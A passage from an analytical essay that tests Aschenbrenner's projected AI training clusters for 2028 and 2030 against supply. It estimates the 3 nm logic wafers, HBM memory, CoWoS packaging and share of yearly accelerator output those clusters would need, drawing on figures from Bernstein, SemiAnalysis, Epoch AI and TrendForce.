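Counting up from a single rack provides a check on both. A Rubin rack holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Nvidia CPUs. Bernstein assumes each CPU die is 800 mm², so the formula gives 64 candidate dies per wafer, about 36 of them good at the yield used above. The number of racks per gigawatt depends on each rack's power and on whether the gigawatt includes cooling.

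| | 220 kW racks, 1 GW including cooling | 220 kW racks, 1 GW for racks alone | 120 kW racks, 1 GW for racks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks | 3,557 | 4,545 | 8,333 |
| Rubins | 256,000 | 327,000 | 600,000 |
| Wafers for compute dies | 14,600 | 18,700 | 34,300 |
| Wafers for processors | 3,600 | 4,500 | 8,300 |
| Total wafers | 18,200 | 23,200 | 42,600 |

The left-hand column uses the rack count from Bernstein's estimate of what a gigawatt costs. The right-hand column uses 120 kW per rack, Bernstein's figure for Rubin in its Terafab analysis. The same analysis used 600 kW for Rubin Ultra, a later version with four compute dies per package.

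The middle column comes within 8% of Bernstein's 25,000 wafers. Rubin Ultra racks give a similar answer. Nvidia planned 576 compute dies for each 600 kW rack, so at 35 good dies per wafer, a gigawatt of those racks would need about 27,000 wafers before counting processors. At 120 kW per Rubin rack, the total matches Bernstein's only if almost every die works, which isn't realistic for dies this large. It is unclear how Bernstein weighted the two kinds of rack, but its figure is consistent with ordinary yields.

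Patel's figure is much harder to reach. The compute dies and processors in the left-hand column account for only a third of his 3 nm wafers. At 35 good dies per wafer, 55,000 wafers would provide about 7.5 large dies for each of the 256,000 Rubins. Each Rubin has two, and its share of a processor adds another half a die. Patel says that most of Nvidia's switches and network chips will also be on 3 nm by the end of 2026, but five more large dies per accelerator seems too many for those.

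Low yield alone doesn't explain the gap either. If the wafers held only compute dies and processors, Patel's total would mean 12 good dies per wafer, a yield of about 19%, far below the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Both causes together could explain the gap. With a yield of 35%, the switches and network chips would have to take up about as much silicon as the compute dies. That is conceivable for the first months of a new product, but Patel didn't break down his figure.

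He may also have assumed less power per chip. With 120 kW racks, compute dies and processors would need 42,600 wafers, leaving a plausible 12,400 for everything else. But Bernstein's later estimate of 220 kW per rack and CoreWeave's early test both suggest that the racks draw much more power.

The SemiAnalysis calculation about smartphones suggests that Patel's figure of 55,000 wasn't a misstatement. At his ratio, 700,000 Rubins would take about 150,000 wafers of 3 nm. If that is a quarter of what smartphones use, smartphones take 600,000 wafers, or 30% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026. This is plausible, since SemiAnalysis puts AI's share at just under 60%. If a Rubin needed only its two compute dies, smartphones' share would come out at only 8%, which is far too little for a market that includes Apple. The calculation shows that SemiAnalysis consistently counts four or five Rubins per 3 nm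 wafer, where the compute dies alone would allow 17, but it isn't independent evidence, since Patel runs the firm.

The gap between Patel's count and the rebuilt one remains unexplained. If Patel is right, Aschenbrenner's constant of 35 H100e per wafer is accurate by accident. A gigawatt powers 256,000 Rubins, equivalent to 2.3 million H100e in 8-bit arithmetic. Dividing that by Patel's 61,000 wafers gives 37 H100e per wafer. In 16-bit arithmetic, the result would be 17.

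### Shares for 2028 and 2030

TSMC will make more wafers by the time anyone builds these clusters. UDN's supply-chain sources expect 3 nm capacity of 210,000 wafers a month and 2 nm capacity of 110,000 by the middle of 2027, though TSMC did not comment on the report. Adding 5 nm at its 2026 rate would bring the total to about 6.4 million wafers a year, minus any 5 nm capacity TSMC loses by converting lines. Wei has also announced new 3 nm plants that should start volume production in Taiwan and Arizona in 2027, and in Taiwan and Japan in 2028.

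The table's shares are upper estimates for 2028 and 2030 because they use output that has already happened or nearly has. The table applies Bernstein's and Patel's ratios to 10 GW and 100 GW, the power Aschenbrenner gives for the two clusters. If Bernstein's terawatt counts only rack power, the wafer counts based on it should be about a fifth lower. Patel's 100 GW corresponds to roughly 100 million H100e in 16-bit terms, and the next row shows the smaller number of Rubins that would supply 100 million H100e in 8-bit terms. The last row covers the 21 GW of Rubins that a trillion dollars would buy at Bernstein's prices.

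| Method | Wafers, 2028 cluster | Share of 2026 output | Wafers, 2030 cluster | Share of 2025 output | Share of 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100s, 35 per wafer | 286,000 | 5.6% | 2.86 million | 75% | 56% |
| Blackwell, compute dies | 229,000 | 4.5% | 2.29 million | 60% | 45% |
| Rubin, compute dies, 16-bit | 143,000 | 2.8% | 1.43 million | 37% | 28% |
| Rubin, compute dies, 8-bit | 65,000 | 1.3% | 0.65 million | 17% | 13% |
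| Bernstein, by power | 251,000 | 4.9% | 2.51 million | 66% | 49% |
| Patel, by power | 610,000 | 12% | 6.1 million | 159% | 120% |
| Patel, by 8-bit speed | 269,000 | 5.3% | 2.69 million | 70% | 53% |
| Patel, for $1 trillion | – | – | 1.3 million | 34% | 26% |

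## The high-bandwidth memory and packaging one cluster needs

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expected high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging to limit AI chip production sooner than logic wafers would. He called both "key bottlenecks" but comparatively easy to scale, and he didn't estimate how much of either the cluster would need. Both amounts can be calculated from the number of accelerator packages, because each package carries a fixed number of gigabytes of HBM and takes up a fixed area on a packaging wafer.

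### Gigabytes in one cluster

Ten million H100s, at 80 GB each, hold 0.8 exabytes (800 million GB) of HBM in 50 million stacks. The 2030 cluster of 100 million H100s would hold 8 exabytes.

Newer chips carry more memory per package, but a cluster needs fewer packages. The table shows the total memory for each chip, which is the number of packages needed for 10 million H100e times the memory per package.

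| Accelerator | HBM per package | Packages for 10 million H100e | HBM per H100e | HBM for 10 million H100e | HBM for 100 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 10 million | 80 GB | 0.80 EB | 8.0 EB |
| B200 | 180 GB | 4.4 million | 79 GB | 0.79 EB | 7.9 EB |
| B300 | 288 GB | 4.4 million | 127 GB | 1.27 EB | 12.7 EB |
| Ironwood | 192 GB | 4.3 million | 83 GB | 0.83 EB | 8.3 EB |
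| Rubin, 16-bit speed | 288 GB | 2.5 million | 71 GB | 0.71 EB | 7.1 EB |
| Rubin, 8-bit speed | 288 GB | 1.1 million | 33 GB | 0.33 EB | 3.3 EB |

A cluster of B300s needs the most high-bandwidth memory, although the total falls to 1.15 exabytes in Nvidia's racks, where Blackwell chips run about 10% faster. Rubin has the same 288 GB as the B300 but is faster, so it has less memory per H100-equivalent.

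That fall may not last. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) expects Rubin Ultra to carry 384 GB per GPU in 2027, and custom AI chips to go from 96 or 192 GB to 216 or 288 GB during 2026. Counterpoint Research's *HBM Demand for AI Server Compute ASICs to Grow 35x by 2028* (2026) forecasts that the average custom chip will have almost five times as much memory in 2028 as in 2024, and attributes the rise to the shift from training models to running them. A running model keeps a record in memory of the text it is processing, and the record grows with the text.

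A cluster's owner can also trade off memory against other resources. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis says that arithmetic speed, network speed, memory speed or memory capacity can limit a group of accelerators, and that many accelerators run without filling their memory. The table therefore gives the memory the cluster would contain, which can be more than a given training run would use.

### How much HBM the world makes

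SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM in these chips. Epoch AI uses Micron's estimates of the HBM market's value, which were $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025.

Converting the $35 billion into gigabytes requires a price. Epoch AI uses $12–15 per gigabyte for HBM2e, but most of the memory sold in 2025 was a newer generation. Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* reports a forecast that HBM4, the generation in Rubin, will triple in price to $53 per gigabyte in 2027, which implies a starting price of about $18. At $12 to $18 per gigabyte, the $35 billion bought 1.9 to 2.9 exabytes.

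A second estimate starts from total DRAM capacity. TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) cites the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times for a world capacity of 40 exabytes in 2026 and growth of only 10–15% a year, which implies 35–36 exabytes in 2025. TrendForce itself estimates HBM's share of all DRAM bits at about 8% by the end of 2025, 9% by the end of 2026 and 13% by the end of 2027.

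| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM market | $18 billion | $35 billion | – | – |
| HBM output, from the market's value | 1.0–1.5 EB | 1.9–2.9 EB | – | – |
| HBM share of DRAM bits, end of year | – | 8% | 9% | 13% |
| HBM output, from its share of bits | – | 2.8–2.9 EB | 3.6 EB | 5.7–6.0 EB |

For 2025, the two methods agree at the top of the first method's range. The second method's estimate is probably slightly high, because it applies a share reached at the end of the year to the whole year. The comparisons below use 2.5 exabytes for 2025 and 3.6 exabytes for 2026.

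| Accelerator | 2028 cluster, share of 2025 output | 2028 cluster, share of 2026 output | 2030 cluster, share of 2025 output | 2030 cluster, share of 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 32% | 22% | 320% | 220% |
| B300 | 51% | 35% | 510% | 350% |
| Rubin, 16-bit speed | 28% | 20% | 280% | 200% |
| Rubin, 8-bit speed | 13% | 9% | 130% | 90% |

In most cases the 2028 cluster would need between a fifth and a third of the HBM made in 2026. The 2030 cluster would need two to three and a half times 2026 output, unless its owner filled it with Rubins and counted their speed in 8-bit arithmetic. TrendForce's share implies output of 6 exabytes in 2027, which is still less than the 7.1 exabytes the 2030 cluster needs in the 16-bit row. At Bernstein's prices, $1 trillion would buy only 5.4 million Rubins, which hold 1.6 exabytes, or 43% of 2026 output.

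Commercial Times also estimated that cloud services would need about 3 exabytes of high-speed memory in 2026. It allowed 1.5 exabytes for Google, Amazon and OpenAI to run their models (half of it spare capacity), 0.8 for Meta, Apple and the Chinese market, and 0.5 for training. The total includes some GDDR7, a cheaper fast memory, so it isn't exactly comparable with the HBM figure. The 0.8 exabytes in a cluster of 10 million H100s would be more than the newspaper allowed for all the world's training.

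Memory would also be a large part of the budget. The 7.1 exabytes for the 2030 cluster's Rubins would cost about $130 billion at $18 per gigabyte and $380 billion at $53. For comparison, the logic dies for 100 million H100s would cost about $50 billion at 5 nm prices. Patel said in March that about a third of what the largest technology companies invest this year goes to memory. His figure counts part of Nvidia's profit margin as memory cost. The $380 billion would be a similar share of a trillion dollars.

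### Why a gigabyte of HBM takes three or four gigabytes' worth of wafer

HBM dies are made in the same kind of factory as the DRAM in a laptop, but each wafer yields fewer gigabytes because the stack has to deliver data so quickly. Space along a processor's edge is scarce, so Patel compares the two kinds of memory by how much data each can move across the same length of edge. An HBM4 stack is 11 to 13 mm wide and sends 2,048 bits at a time, about ten billion times a second, for a total of roughly 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary DDR5 memory in the same space sends 64 or 128 bits at a time and reaches 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, which makes HBM 20 to 40 times as fast.

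A die with such a wide connection needs room for thousands of vertical copper channels and the circuits that drive them. That room cannot hold memory cells, so the die is larger for the same number of bits. Stacking also wastes good dies. If each of twelve layers had a 99% chance of bonding properly, 11% of the stacks would fail, and most of the dies in those stacks would be good.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the penalty at three to four times in his interview with Dylan Patel, and Commercial Times uses four for HBM and 1.7 for GDDR7. Figures from TrendForce imply a lower penalty for HBM. TrendForce expects HBM to take 22% of DRAM wafers and supply 9% of the bits at the end of 2026. The other 78% of wafers would supply 91% of the bits, so a gigabyte of HBM would use 2.9 times as much wafer as a gigabyte of other DRAM. The same calculation gives 2.5 for 2025 and 2.9 for 2027.

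By TrendForce's figures, 3.6 exabytes of HBM take up 22% of the world's DRAM wafers, or about 6% per exabyte. At that rate, the 2028 cluster would need 5% of those wafers with H100s, 8% with B300s, or 4% with Rubins in 16-bit terms. The 2030 cluster would need 49%, 77% or 44%, respectively. If each exabyte of HBM displaces four exabytes of ordinary DRAM, the 8 exabytes in 100 million H100s would displace 32 exabytes, compared with a total DRAM output of 40 exabytes.

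Wafers are harder to count because memory companies seldom publish die sizes. One item on a news-ranking site, Backlist's *HBM4E die size points to a memory supply bottleneck through 2030*, gives about 145–150 mm² for a 32-gigabit (4 GB) die of HBM4E, the generation after Rubin's. By the formula used above for logic dies, about 424 of these fit on a wafer, which would supply 1,700 GB if every die worked. At the 70% yield that Tom's Hardware assumes for HBM, a wafer supplies about 1,190 GB.

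At that rate, 10 million H100s need 670,000 DRAM wafers and 100 million need 6.7 million. The Rubins that supply 100 million H100e in 16-bit arithmetic need 6 million DRAM wafers, over four times the number of wafers needed for their compute dies. These counts are probably too low for today's chips, because they are based on a generation of memory that the H100, the B300 and Rubin do not use.

But DRAM factories are larger and cheaper than logic factories. According to Tom's Hardware, a modern DRAM plant makes 100,000 to 200,000 wafers a month and costs at least $20 billion. Three or four such plants could make 6 to 7 million wafers a year.

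Dwarkesh Patel suggested that accelerators built with ordinary DRAM would avoid the penalty and might suit AI agents that work without anyone waiting for an answer. Dylan Patel objected that the processor would sit idle while its data arrived, wasting expensive logic to save memory. He also thinks customers would refuse a slower model. He estimates that Anthropic could already run Opus 4.6 at half the speed for a quarter or a fifth of the price, and says it does not offer this because nobody wants it.

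### DRAM wafers per gigawatt

Patel estimated that a gigawatt of Rubins needs 170,000 DRAM wafers. Bernstein estimated that Terafab's terawatt needs 15.824 million HBM wafers, but the amount per gigawatt depends on whether that count covers a month or a year.

Tom's Hardware reads it as a year's supply and concludes that about nine DRAM plants would be enough. That would be about 16,000 wafers per gigawatt, a tenth of Patel's figure. Bernstein's total of 358 factories rules this out. Bernstein assumes each factory makes 50,000 wafers a month, so 358 factories make 17.9 million. The 25.116 million logic wafers needed a year come to 2.1 million a month, which leaves 15.8 million for HBM. Wallstreetcn's *Bernstein "Pours Cold Water"* (2026) confirms this, reporting that Bernstein estimated 7 to 18 million wafers a month, most of them for HBM.

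Wafer capacity also counts against the yearly reading. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab* attributes 22.4 million of the logic wafers to Rubin Ultra, so Bernstein's high case consists of Rubin Ultra racks. A terawatt would run 1.67 million of these racks at 600 kW each, and each rack has 144 four-die packages. Even if a package had only the 384 GB that TrendForce expects per GPU, the yearly reading would require 5,800 GB from each memory wafer. That is more than three times the capacity of a wafer of the dies described above, even if every die worked.

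Bernstein's high case is therefore 190 million HBM wafers a year, or 190,000 per gigawatt, and the number of DRAM plants rises from nine to more than a hundred. The low case is seven million wafers a month for all kinds of chip, which is 84 million a year, or 84,000 per gigawatt, so its HBM alone must be less than half of the high figure.

Patel's 170,000 is near the top of that range, but the two figures cover different things. Bernstein counted GPUs, HBM and ordinary processors, and left out networking, optical, analogue and power chips. Its list does not include the ordinary DRAM that the processors use. Patel spoke of DRAM wafers in general, which could include that memory, but he did not break the number down. His gigawatt also refers to IT power, which excludes cooling and losses.

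At 220 kW per rack, a gigawatt of servers holds 327,000 Rubins with 94 million GB of HBM. At 1,190 GB per wafer, that memory takes 79,000 wafers, less than half of Patel's figure. At 120 kW per rack, a gigawatt holds 600,000 Rubins, and their HBM takes 145,000 wafers. That is 85% of his figure, and ordinary DRAM could account for the rest. His logic wafer count also fits better at 120 kW, the rack power Bernstein used for Rubin in the same month as Patel's interview. Patel may have assumed more Rubins per gigawatt than the finished racks allow.

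Aschenbrenner's power figures for his clusters include cooling, so either ratio applies only to the servers' share of the gigawatts, about 78% in Bernstein's later estimate for Rubin. The same adjustment lowers Patel's logic wafer count for the 2028 cluster from 610,000 to about 480,000.

| Method | DRAM wafers, 2028 cluster | DRAM wafers, 2030 cluster |
|---|---|---|
| H100s, 1,190 GB per wafer | 0.67 million | 6.7 million |
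| B300s, 1,190 GB per wafer | 1.1 million | 11 million |
| Rubins, 16-bit speed | 0.60 million | 6.0 million |
| Rubins, 8-bit speed | 0.27 million | 2.7 million |
| Patel, by power | 1.3 million | 13 million |
| Bernstein's high case, by power | 1.5 million | 15 million |

Bernstein estimates the world's installed capacity for memory and for logic at 4 nm and below to be about 5 million wafers a month, or 60 million a year. The last two rows would use 22% and 25% of that capacity for a single cluster in 2030.

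### Packages on a packaging wafer

In a CoWoS package, the logic dies and HBM stacks sit on an interposer, a piece of silicon that contains only wiring. TSMC cuts interposers from 300 mm wafers, so the number of accelerators per wafer depends on the interposer's size. Epoch AI estimates that size by adding the areas of the logic dies and the HBM stacks, with each stack covering 11 × 11 mm.

An H100's 814 mm² logic die and five 121 mm² memory stacks total 1,419 mm², and the formula for dies on a round wafer gives 32 packages per wafer. A Blackwell's two dies of about 825 mm² and eight stacks total 2,618 mm², and the formula gives 14. Fewer Blackwells fit because each package takes up more area and because larger rectangles leave more of the round wafer's edge unused. The 32 H100s cover 64% of the wafer, and the 14 Blackwells cover 52%.

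Some packages also fail. Epoch AI estimates yields of 95–99% for the simpler version of CoWoS that TSMC uses for the H100, and somewhat lower yields for the version it introduced with Blackwell. The table assumes a 95% yield for every chip and the same layout for Rubin as for Blackwell.

| Accelerator | Packages per wafer | H100e per wafer | CoWoS wafers for 10 million H100e | CoWoS wafers for 100 million H100e |
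|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 32 | 32 | 330,000 | 3.3 million |
| Blackwell | 14 | 32 | 330,000 | 3.3 million |
| Rubin, 16-bit speed | 14 | 57 | 190,000 | 1.9 million |
| Rubin, 8-bit speed | 14 | 124 | 85,000 | 0.85 million |

Blackwell saves no packaging over the H100, because it does 2.3 times the work and takes 2.3 times the space on the wafer. Rubin saves some because it is faster at the same size, although wider HBM4 stacks could reduce the number of packages per wafer from 14 to 13.

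These counts leave out the gaps between the components, so they are somewhat optimistic. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and JP Morgan estimates 192,000. If Nvidia made the 5 million processors that Aschenbrenner expected for that year, most of them of the H100's generation, each wafer carried about 27. A cluster of 10 million H100s would then need about 370,000 wafers.

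To reduce the area lost at the wafer's edge, TSMC is developing CoPoS (chip-on-panel-on-substrate), which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) puts pilot production in mid-2027. TrendForce expects Feynman, Nvidia's architecture after Rubin, to be the first chip to use the process, with full production between 2028 and 2029. If that schedule holds, the 2030 cluster could consist largely of chips that use no CoWoS wafers, and the counts above would overstate its needs.

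### Packaging capacity from 2023 to 2026

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures come from analysts and the trade press. Epoch AI collected estimates for the end of each year. For 2026, the table uses the newer estimate of 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month that TrendForce reported in June. The shares are based on twelve months of capacity at the midpoint of each range.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month | Yearly rate | 2028 cluster, H100 or Blackwell | 2028 cluster, Rubin 16-bit | 2030 cluster, H100 or Blackwell | 2030 cluster, Rubin 16-bit |
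|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | 0.17 million | 190% | 110% | 1,900% | 1,100% |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 0.45 million | 73% | 41% | 730% | 410% |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 0.84 million | 39% | 22% | 390% | 220% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 120,000–140,000 | 1.56 million | 21% | 12% | 210% | 120% |

Epoch AI's year-end estimates imply that TSMC could package about 26,000 wafers a month in June 2024, when Aschenbrenner published the essays. At that rate, a 2028 cluster of H100s or Blackwells would have needed all of TSMC's packaging lines for about 13 months. At the rate expected for the end of 2026, it would need them for about two and a half months. The yearly rates are based on capacity at the end of December, so they overstate how many wafers TSMC packages in a year when capacity is rising. Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia imply about 640,000 wafers for all of 2025.

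Forecasts of CoWoS capacity have mostly been too low. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) reported an expected 90,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, and Epoch AI's range in May 2026 was still 90,000 to 110,000. The June estimate is about 45% above TrendForce's figure. It also adds 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month at other packaging companies, which would bring the industry close to 200,000. KGI's *Further upside for CoWoS capacity expansion* (2026), a broker's note from March, raised its forecast for TSMC from 155,000 to 170,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. A year at 170,000 wafers a month would cover the 2030 cluster with about 9% to spare, if the cluster were made up of Rubins counted by their 16-bit performance.

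### Whether memory and packaging were easy to scale

Aschenbrenner argued that HBM and packaging were comparatively easy to scale, citing the entirely new packaging plants TSMC was building in 2024 and the alternatives to CoWoS that Nvidia was starting to find. He offered no similar evidence for HBM, and the two have developed differently since.

Packaging capacity grew almost fivefold in two years, from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 70,000 at the end of 2025. TrendForce reported from TSMC's symposium in May that the company expects capacity to rise by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, which compounds to about nineteenfold. The number of packages grew less than the number of wafers, because a wafer holds 32 H100 packages but only 14 Blackwell packages. If the lines had switched completely from H100s to Blackwells over those two years, the number of packages would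 have only doubled. Measured in H100e, output would still have grown almost fivefold.

The shortage eased as a result but did not disappear. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024, 99% in the first quarter of 2025, and between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025. Investors quoted by the Taiwanese press in June 2026 still put the gap between supply and demand at about 20%, and expected it to narrow to 10% by the end of the year.

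Packaging is a simpler process than making logic or memory dies, and its plants cost less. Tom's Hardware puts each phase of a packaging plant at $2–3.5 billion, compared with $25–35 billion for a 2 nm logic plant. KGI says the remaining limits are land, trained staff and cleanrooms, and thinks TSMC will give CoWoS part of a building meant for another way of joining chips. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes the sugarcane fields of Taibao, a city of about 40,000 people, becoming one of the world's largest packaging sites.

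HBM sales also rose quickly, from $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The four American designers spent 2.6 times as much on HBM in 2025 as in 2024, while the market grew to 1.9 times its 2024 size. Much of that increase came from taking share from other buyers. The designers' share rose from 66% to about 90%, partly because American export controls stopped most sales to China from the end of 2024. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung sent Chinese customers around 7 million stacks in the final month before the controls. At 16 GB each, those stacks held as much memory as 1.4 million H100s.

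By the last quarter of 2025 the four designers' share had reached 97%, so further growth has to come from new production. In May 2026 Epoch AI described all three suppliers as effectively sold out and expected the shortage to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the lithography machines to equip them. In September TrendForce's *3Q26 HBM Market Dynamics and Forecast* (2026) still described supply as tight, although it was raising its shipment forecasts.

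Patel blames the delay on the previous slump. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built almost no factories for three or four years. Prices didn't rise until about a year after it became clear that AI models would need much more memory, and the companies took another three to six months to start building. A plant takes two years to build, so he expects no meaningful new capacity before late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, Micron has bought a Taiwanese factory that made older kinds of chips, and the other two companies are increasing output at their existing sites.

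Aschenbrenner thought HBM had little existing capacity to draw on because it was so specialised. That was true of the lines that stack the dies, but the dies themselves are made from DRAM wafers, and HBM used only about 18% of those at the end of 2025. Memory makers are already moving more wafers to HBM, and TrendForce expects its share to reach 30% by the end of 2027.

Since early 2026, memory makers have had less reason to move wafers to HBM. TrendForce calculates that in the first quarter a wafer of ordinary server memory began to bring in more revenue than a wafer of HBM. Suppliers set HBM prices once a year, while ordinary DRAM prices rose every quarter. TrendForce expects HBM contract prices to rise several times over in 2027 as suppliers use the higher revenue from ordinary memory in negotiations. The HBM market's value will then be a poor guide to output, since it could triple without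 any increase in the gigabytes produced.

Most of the wafers switched to HBM would otherwise go into phones, computers and other consumer devices. Those devices account for more than half of memory demand, according to Patel, whose firm expects smartphone sales to drop from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 or 600 million in 2027. Each gigabyte of HBM takes the wafer area of three or four gigabytes of phone memory, so the freed capacity would yield far fewer gigabytes of HBM. The lost sales would also be mostly cheap phones with little memory, so each one would free little capacity.

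Memory speed has grown faster than memory capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the total bandwidth of the HBM shipped with AI chips (how much data it can move each second) has grown by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 each year. Each generation of stack is faster, so that trend is a poor guide to growth in gigabytes, which on TrendForce's shares will rise by about a quarter in 2026 and by about 60% in 2027. A shortage of gigabytes therefore limits some uses more than others, because a job held back by memory speed gains from each new generation even if the chip's capacity stays the same.

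The shipments in Aschenbrenner's industry table would strain memory supply far more than either cluster. The table's 2030 row implies about 485 million H100e shipped in one year. They would need 39 exabytes of HBM at the H100's 80 GB each, or 16 exabytes at Rubin's 33 GB per H100e, measured by 8-bit performance. Each exabyte takes 6% of the world's DRAM wafers, so even the smaller figure would use almost every DRAM wafer made in 2026, leaving little for phones, computers or servers. Packaging the same amount of compute would take 4.1 million CoWoS wafers with Rubins, 2.6 times the yearly rate expected for the end of 2026, or 16 million with Blackwells.

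## One cluster against a year of world chip output

Companies build clusters from finished accelerators, so the most direct measure of a cluster's size is its share of the accelerators the world makes in a year. Aschenbrenner gives both cluster sizes and industry shipments in H100-equivalents (H100e), so dividing cluster size by annual shipments gives that share. From 2026 on, the shipment figures are implied by his power and wafer columns.

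| Year | Largest cluster (H100e) | Accelerators shipped that year (H100e) | Cluster's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | 5–10 million | 1–2% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 24–26 million | 4% |
| 2028 | 10 million | 97–105 million | 10% |
| 2030 | 100 million | 420–485 million | 21–24% |

The largest cluster's share of annual chip output grows by a factor of 1.58 each year, because the cluster grows 3.2-fold while shipments only double. Over six years the share grows about 16-fold, from 1–2% in 2024 to 16–31% in 2030. If both rates continued, one cluster would need a whole year's output by about 2033, so before then either the cluster would have to grow more slowly or chip output would have to grow faster.

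In a footnote to Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner attributes the rising share to consolidation. Many companies owned clusters close to the largest size in 2024, and he expected a few leading laboratories to take over the field. OpenAI's growth fits that expectation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025.

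Epoch AI also gives an example in which two laboratories hold 20% of the world's AI computing power and grow a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production. Maintaining fourfold growth would then require the industry's capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. The largest cluster faces the same limit, and reaches it sooner if one company has to share its chips among several uses.

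Aschenbrenner wrote that the entire chip output of 2024, which he put at 5–10 million H100e, would be almost enough for the cluster in his 2028 row, which costs hundreds of billions of dollars and needs 10 million H100e. Actual output was about 5 million in 2024, half of what that cluster needs, and about 13 million in 2025, 3 million more than it needs. On his own shipment figures, 2028 is the first year whose output would fill the 100-million-H100e cluster, two years before he expects anyone to build it. He did not think any company could buy a full year's production, and made the comparison only to show that chip factories were already large enough.

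### Several years or several sites

A builder could collect chips over several years, but this would help little because output would be much smaller in the earlier years. If shipments grow at a steady rate between the years given in the industry table, they reach about 217 million H100e in 2029. An owner who bought 50 million in 2029 and 50 million in 2030 for the 2030 cluster would take 23% of output in the first year and 10% in the second. The 23% is about the same share as if the owner had bought everything in 2030. Three equal purchases in 2028, 2029 and 2030 would take 34%, 15% and 7%.

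Buying in proportion to each year's output works better, because the owner would take 14% of the chips made in 2029 and 2030, or about 12.5% of those made from 2028 to 2030. A company that already owned the largest cluster of 2029, with 32 million H100e, could instead keep those chips and add 68 million, or 14% of 2030 output. In each case, some of the chips would be a generation old and would use more electricity for the same work.

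Spreading the cluster over several sites would not change the number of chips it needs. Aschenbrenner called distributed training a key uncertainty because finding power would be much easier if a company could divide the load among 100 locations. Each site would then need 1 GW for the 2030 cluster, about what the largest sites of 2026 use.

If a company could train one model on all its sites at once, those sites would count as one cluster. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e across all its sites at the end of 2025, while the largest single site in the world, Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, had 470,000 according to Epoch AI. OpenAI had added about 1.3 million H100e during the year, a tenth of the chips sold. Counted this way, one cluster could have taken 10% of a year's output in 2025, three years earlier than in Aschenbrenner's tables. That share is an upper limit, because OpenAI also needed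 those chips to serve customers and run experiments.

### Chips made in a year and chips in service

Annual output and installed stock can differ greatly when production is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if chips take three months to go from sale to service, and about 12 million if they take six. In May 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months, and later that year it reported that it took weeks. The full delay can be longer, because a chip seller can record a sale before the cloud company receives its servers.

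Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, but this should matter little so far because about 18 million of the 20 million chips were sold in 2024 and 2025.

Aschenbrenner's power column covers only the chips shipped in each year, so the table below estimates the power demand of the whole stock. It starts from the 1.6 million H100e that Epoch AI counts for 2022 and 2023 and adds the shipments in his industry table, assuming steady growth for the missing years. The second-to-last column uses his figure of 1 kW per chip. The last column uses 1.5 kW for chips sold up to 2024 and 1.16 kW, the Blackwell figure from Abilene, for those sold in 2025. After that, it assumes that the energy efficiency of new chips improves by 26% a year.

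| Year | Shipped in the year | In service at year's end | Power share as printed | Whole stock at 1 kW | Whole stock, chips improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7.5 million | 9 million | 1–2% | 2% | 3% |
| 2026 | 24 million | 47 million | 5% | 10% | 11% |
| 2028 | 97 million | 192 million | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| 2030 | 485 million | 894 million | 100% | 184% | 87% |

At one kilowatt each, the chips in service need nearly twice the published share. Scrapping every chip after four years would lower the 2030 figure only from 184% to 175%. These figures describe demand on the last day of the year. Consumption over the whole year would be lower, about 134% in 2030, because many of the chips arrive partway through.

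Aschenbrenner estimated the chips' power use as a share of American electricity production. He left out older chips, which makes the share too low, and ignored that newer chips use less power, which makes it too high. The two errors nearly cancel by 2030, when the share should be 87% instead of 100%. They don't cancel for 2026 and 2028, when it should be about 11% and 30%. He used American production only for comparison and expected some of the chips to run in other countries.

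A cluster of 100 million H100e would be 11% of the chips in service at the end of 2030. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI already used 10–15% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. A company with the same share in 2030 would have enough chips for Aschenbrenner's cluster, but only if it put nearly all of them into it. The 2030 row therefore depends more on one company concentrating its chips in a single cluster than on a few companies owning a larger share of the world's chips.

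That fits poorly with his expectation that running models for customers will take a strong majority of chips. If customer use took 60% of the 2030 stock, about 360 million H100e would remain for training and research, enough for three such clusters. A company that divided its own chips the same way would need about 28% of the world's stock to have 100 million left for training.

### Shipments from 2024 to 2028

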